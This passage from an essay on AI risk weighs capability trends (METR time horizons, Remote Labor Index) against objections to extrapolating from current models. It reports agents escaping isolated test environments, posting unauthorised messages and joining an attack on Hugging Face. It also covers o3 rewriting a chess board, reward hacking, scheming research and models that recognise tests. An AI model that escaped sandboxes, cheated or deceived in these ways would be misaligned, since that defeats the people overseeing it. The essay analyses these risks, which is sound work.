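Here α and β describe the agent's initial tendency to act or hold back. If both are 1, the chance falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent after 98 experiences, but never reaches zero. In a test with 10,000 agents, 1 per cent would be 100 agents, and at OpenAI a single agent's message was enough to start the main message board. The alternative in the model is a fixed prohibition, which is never broken but can't be corrected if it is wrong. Real prohibitions are less secure. OpenAI's isolated test environment was supposed to be one, but the agents found flaws in it.

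### Time horizons

This would matter much less if agents still gave up or failed after a few minutes, as they did until recently. METR measures their progress by testing models on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and recording or estimating how long each takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time.

For example, a model with a horizon of eight hours might complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. If its horizon grew to 40 hours and the curve kept its shape, it would complete 80 per cent of five-hour tasks. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long a model can work reliably or how long it takes to do a task.

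METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew about 3.3 times a year. In November 2026 it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about ten times a year.

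The faster growth may be connected with RL. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier update, reported growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Ord made a similar forecast about gains from RL. The latest figures show no slowdown yet, though developers have improved much else besides RL and the forecast has another year to run.

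On a chart where each step up is a doubling, the trend in time horizons looks fairly smooth, with a steeper slope in recent years, but the steps aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, took a much larger one.

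The length of the horizon is also less certain than its rate of growth. METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January 2026 set, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

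A program can check the answers to almost all of these tasks, and RL works best on tasks of this kind. METR's update added some that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Skill on narrow tasks now generalizes much more than it did in the Atari agents, but so far it has spread more easily to longer tasks than to tasks without a clear measure of success.

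### Other measures of the pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched it. Epoch AI considered Fable's score above trend, but five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, a small departure from a steady rise.

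Progress looks far more abrupt on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and co-authors introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic published the later figures in November 2026.

| Agent | Projects completed to a professional standard | Odds of success |
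|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 1 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | 1 to 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 1 to 1.4 |

The second step in the table is slightly larger than the first in percentage points, but the odds improved tenfold in the first step and less than threefold in the second. As with emergent abilities, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends partly on the scale used. For someone who does this kind of work, the percentage probably matters more, and it rose from negligible to two projects in five within 13 months.

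The clearest jump in a single ability came from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The jump was large enough to upset a defender's plans for the year, but it was limited to one part of cybersecurity.

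The incidents look more sudden than the changes in any of these measures. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they reached the edge of their test environment, and the long-running model got past it after an hour. A moderate increase in persistence and skill may have been enough to produce that difference. The incidents also seemed sudden partly because people were slow to notice or understand them. Agents at OpenAI left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and one of its teams saw such messages later that month, but the people who responded to an outage in July did not understand the messages' significance. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August.

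### AI that speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden takeoff relied on AI systems improving AI systems. Developers now have some conflicting evidence about this from their own work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

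The two statements could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI help could be necessary just to keep the index rising at the same rate. The figure of 88 per cent is also consistent with either a small or a large speedup. If people spent as long as before on those changes and no time on the rest, they would work only about 14 per cent faster. If AI also halved the time they spent on each change, they would work more than twice as fast. Even then, research might speed up much less than programming, because experiments would still need computing power.

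A heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 gives a higher estimate for another company. According to Newsroom America, the study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, and this raised fears of runaway self-improvement. At double the pace, a year of progress would take six months, leaving outsiders much less time to respond. But a single estimate for one company can't show whether each speed-up is leading to others, as a runaway process would require.

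## Objections to extrapolating from today's systems

None of the systems in these experiments and incidents could have taken lasting control from people, so forecasts of dangerous agency have to extrapolate from weaker systems to stronger ones. Sceptics object that the evidence is poor, that the systems are too erratic or of the wrong kind, or that ability alone gives a system little power. Some of the most worried researchers also reject extrapolation, because they think good behaviour in today's systems is weak evidence that later ones will behave well.

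### Scheming and the ape-language studies

In the 1960s and 1970s several researchers believed they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim repeatedly demanded an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

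Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on scheming has repeated these mistakes. They object that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and too readily describe models as having beliefs and desires. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

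In a well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. One study counted unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they may have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the study's finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.

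Critics' best example concerns conflicting instructions. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. Nobody would worry if it sometimes recommended the first and sometimes the second. The models in Palisade's shutdown test also had conflicting instructions, yet people cite their inconsistent behavior as evidence of a threat to humanity.

How serious these criticisms are depends on what an experiment is for. One clear example may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens requires a comparison. Describing models as having beliefs and desires is also easier to defend than the critics allow. If users nearly always meet the same character, what that character seems to want helps predict what it will do. This holds even if the model is, as the critics suggest, like an actor whose performance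 as a gangster reveals little about the actor.

Research since 2025 has met some of the criticism. Højmark and colleagues compared two copies of one model with opposite beliefs about graders, the kind of control Summerfield's team asked for, and the 2026 breaches were not stories written to provoke a model. The objection remains strong against tests such as InstrumentalEval, where a change of wording can greatly alter the score. Summerfield and colleagues also concede one flaw in their comparison with chimpanzees, which is that a chimpanzee's abilities stay much the same, while a model that fails a test this year may have a successor that passes it.

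### Consistent and random errors

A system with a dangerous goal of its own would presumably pursue it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in this way by giving them the same task many times, usually at least 30. If a model makes the same mistake every time, something systematic is probably causing it. If its mistakes vary, they are less likely to serve a single wrong goal. The researchers split the error into two parts:

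error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely individual results scatter around that average. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes a coding test and 0 if it fails, so the correct score is 1. If the model passes in half of its attempts, its average score is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the target, so bias² is 0.25. Each score is also 0.5 away from the average, so the variance is 0.25 too. The total error is 0.5, and half of it is incoherent.

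| Attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

On a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence always equals the pass rate. A model that always fails because the problem is too hard therefore counts as perfectly coherent, even though it has no goal of failing.

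The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This might be because hard questions take longer, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of length, since a short argument may make only one answer plausible while a longer one could lead to several.

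The effect of model size was more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but causes a meltdown because it gets distracted by French poetry.

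*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique, argues that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent but would rarely miss its target. It also argues that a small model's bias usually reflects a lack of ability, so the decline in bias in larger models doesn't show whether a very capable system would have a wrong goal. A member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because the study measured only whether errors were consistent across attempts. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that even this narrower measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

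Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that a system with tiny, random errors would be good to have, because its failures wouldn't add up to the pursuit of a bad goal. He also said that a schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome that people didn't want. But the bias would show up only if researchers tested the schemer in a situation where it acts on its goal. In ordinary tests it would behave well and make few errors, random or consistent.

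Some failures in 2026 were far from random. Most of the OpenAI agents active on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and in Anthropic's simulation Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. By the calculation above, only 20 per cent of its error was incoherent. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, who thought the tasks they used had sound objectives. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers train them towards the wrong objective, and they conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. Their study is therefore some evidence against models developing goals that training didn't reward, but it gives little reason to worry less about flawed graders.

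### Sensible moves on a wrong map

An agent with a steady goal can also make mistakes that look aimless if it is wrong about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* provides evidence of this from its grid experiment, which tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on grids 7 to 15 squares wide. The researchers trained a small separate network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, to find out where the model placed itself, the walls and the target. This network identified roughly 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly.

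On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. About 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on that map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves by an agent with an imprecise map of the grid. But the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the reconstruction, so the reconstruction missed some of the information the model had.

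The researchers could also predict some of the model's plans. They predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time using its activity just after it had finished reasoning, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Using its activity before the reasoning, they predicted the next five moves exactly in about 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent by guessing. However, changing the activity in a single layer didn't change the model's moves, so nobody has shown that it acts on the map the researchers decoded.

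One variation bears on whether models bring their own preferences to a task. When a locked door blocked the way, gpt-oss-20b fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. Langosco's maze agents also collected useless keys, but they had learned to collect keys in mazes. The researchers suspect that gpt-oss-20b associates keys with progress because of what it learned in training, for example about games. The preference came from outside the assigned task, though it was weak and the model nearly always reached the target anyway.

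These results count against the claim that language models are too disorganised to pursue anything. The model was pursuing the target, but with limited skill. Its accuracy fell on larger and more cluttered grids, while rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

### The wrong kind of system

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL and co-author of *Reward is enough*, doubts that language models are agents in the sense that matters. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say and have no goal concerning the outside world, so nothing that happens can show them that they acted wrongly. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks language models lack an adequate model of the physical world and can't plan properly. His 2022 proposal, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", describes an agent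 that would predict the results of possible actions and choose those that best meet objectives partly built in by its designers.

If either is right, experiments on language models may be weak evidence about future agents. The objection was stronger when these models learned almost entirely from text. RL now trains them on the results of their actions, such as whether a program works, which is some of the feedback Sutton found missing. They also finish software tasks that take people days. But most still stop learning when training ends, apart from what they can keep in notes or in the current conversation.

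Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees that today's models are a poor guide, but he expects their successors to be much more dangerous. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), about artificial superintelligence, he notes that random actions would almost never achieve anything impressive. He thinks a system can do so in practice in only two ways. It can imitate skilled people, as language models do in pretraining, or it can search for actions that achieve a goal. Systems that imitate people aren't ruthless by default, because most people aren't. But a system that searches for whatever works will lie or steal when that works, unless its designers find a way to prevent it.

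Byrnes then considers two possible futures. If language models continue to rely on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and developers will eventually turn to another kind of system that can. If developers do take language models that far, they will have done it by making the models search for results. He expects both futures to lead to ruthless systems by default. To illustrate the limit on imitation, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years without new data. Humans in a comparable position invented science and industry, and he doubts that today's models could.

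This argument relies on RL having added little to current models, and Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues in support. In later experiments, RL taught models to solve problems they had never solved before, which weakens that premise. An OpenAI model has also disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, which is hard to describe as copying. Byrnes could reply that making one discovery is different from building up a new field over years and remembering it. But if today's models already owe a good part of their ability to RL, their behaviour is mixed evidence about his second future. They have been reckless in some tests, but most of the time they do what users ask.

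Humans also pose a difficulty, because Byrnes believes that their brains rely on RL and planning, yet most people aren't ruthless. He attributes this to evolved social instincts, and he is trying to work out how they operate so that designers could copy them. One reader suggested that language models might get something equivalent from imitating people, and could keep it as RL made them more capable. Byrnes, however, expects the influence of pretraining to fade as a system goes on learning for itself. No experiment has settled this. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on training good behaviour, the improvements survived some further training, but neither company tested whether they would survive years of independent learning.

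Byrnes also says that Claude's niceness is no evidence either way about the later systems he has in mind. He was replying to Liron, who said in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that he had become slightly less worried after using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it works on a task and then stops and waits for the next instruction. Byrnes put the chance of catastrophe at about 90 per cent, with many caveats, though *Foom & Doom 2* describes the technical problem as less intractable than Yudkowsky thinks.

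### The "Era of Experience" dispute

In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Sutton and David Silver expect future agents to learn mostly from their own actions over long periods, with rewards that come from measurements of the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the agent started to do something the user disliked, the user's feedback would adjust the reward.

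Byrnes accepts this forecast in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* but strongly disagrees that such agents would be easy to control. An agent rewarded when its user seems happy has a reason to make the user seem happy by any available means, including drugs. If it loses reward when caught lying, it has a reason to avoid getting caught. This is Cotra's argument about Alex, applied to an agent that never stops learning.

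Continual learning would also change which failures matter most. The CoinRun agent failed because its situation changed after training ended. In the discussion of the same essay, Byrnes points out that an agent that keeps learning soon gets used to a new situation, so it would correct most such errors. The exceptions involve actions that can't be undone and situations the agent deliberately avoids. The agent wouldn't correct errors in the reward, because more experience would only make it better at exploiting them.

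Byrnes doesn't treat current models' cheating as evidence for his view. He regarded o3's dishonesty as a minor training problem that companies would soon fix, and some later models do cheat less, which partly supports this. According to *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), most researchers who work on language models see techniques such as inoculation prompting as real progress on alignment. If Byrnes is right about future systems, these techniques may not work on them.

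The claim that language models are the wrong kind of system to extrapolate from therefore isn't reassuring by itself, because it weakens the evidence from their good behaviour as well as from their failures. If Ord is right that further gains from RL on language models will soon cost too much, developers will also have more reason to try other approaches.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a system's intelligence matters less than its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and cautious organisations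 will hold it back.

They apply this to the system that wants only paperclips. To do much harm, it would need control over factories, money or computers, and people give such control to systems that have proved reliable in smaller jobs. A system that misunderstood its instructions so badly would already have failed at those jobs. This objection concerns the last of the four links, whether a system can act on its goals harmfully.

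Giving a system larger jobs only after it has done smaller ones well works against a clumsy system, but less well against a treacherous one, which would do the smaller jobs properly to get the larger ones. Access can also spread quickly when it is useful. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week by early 2026. Use is uneven, though, and probably below 10 per cent of the population across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A weekly conversation also gives a chatbot very little power, although agents with access to company systems have more.

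The 2026 breaches expose a larger gap in the argument. The models involved were being tested, some of them before release, when they gained access that nobody had meant to give them. Slow adoption may well set the pace at which AI changes most workplaces, but it doesn't limit what a developer's strongest model can reach from inside the developer's own network. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies are easier to defend. They favour making institutions more resilient and limiting what systems can access, and better isolation would have prevented these breaches whatever the models were trying to do.

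### When good behaviour counts for little

Yudkowsky and Soares object to extrapolation for the opposite reason. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). Developers train systems to behave well but can't choose what drives that behaviour. Much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, a system strong enough to take control faces a choice it never faced in testing, and a failure at that point can't be repaired. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

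In their reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object that nothing could refute such a story. They founded a company that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the question, but their objection still deserves an answer.

Part of the answer is that if misbehaviour by today's systems is evidence for a view, its absence must be evidence against it. Suppose a reader gives Yudkowsky and Soares's view a 50 per cent chance of being right, and thinks today's systems would visibly misbehave with a probability of 60 per cent if it is right and 30 per cent if it is wrong. Misbehaviour should then raise the reader's estimate to 67 per cent, and its absence should lower it to 36 per cent. Anyone who cites the breach of Hugging Face in support of the book must accept that a year without such incidents would have been evidence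 against it. A reader could consistently treat both as uninformative, but then the case for the book's conclusion would rest on theory alone.

Some observations we could make before superintelligence exists would count against the view more directly. Researchers might learn to read a system's goals from its internal activity, and find the intended goals in one generation after another. The grid experiment shows how far off this is, since its researchers decoded only a rough map and couldn't show that the model used it. It would also count against the view if a series of increasingly capable systems passed up real chances to gain control of something valuable when they had no reason to suspect a test.

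Christiano and other gradualists can add that opportunities to take control vary in size. A system that couldn't defeat a government might still take over a cluster of computers, so developers should see smaller failures first. In 2026, some models did take smaller opportunities of this kind, their developers investigated, and newer models did better in Anthropic's simulation. Gradualists predicted this sequence of test, failure and repair, though the repair was far from complete.

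Repeated success would be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose nine generations in a row passed such tests. If we began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, the chance that the tenth would fail is about 9 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent would take 98 successes in a row. The calculation also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. And a pass is weaker evidence if a model can recognise that it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

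Evidence from current systems can be useful without applying to all future ones. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* lowers an estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25 to 15 per cent, partly because the reward hacks that models learn today mostly don't favour schemers. That change implies that the evidence is about twice as likely if such systems don't scheme as if they do. But the estimate covers only the first systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, and its author's view of systems far beyond human ability has changed little. For those systems, the gradualist answer depends on developers having enough time between generations to find and correct failures. They will have less time if AI is already doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR's estimate suggests.
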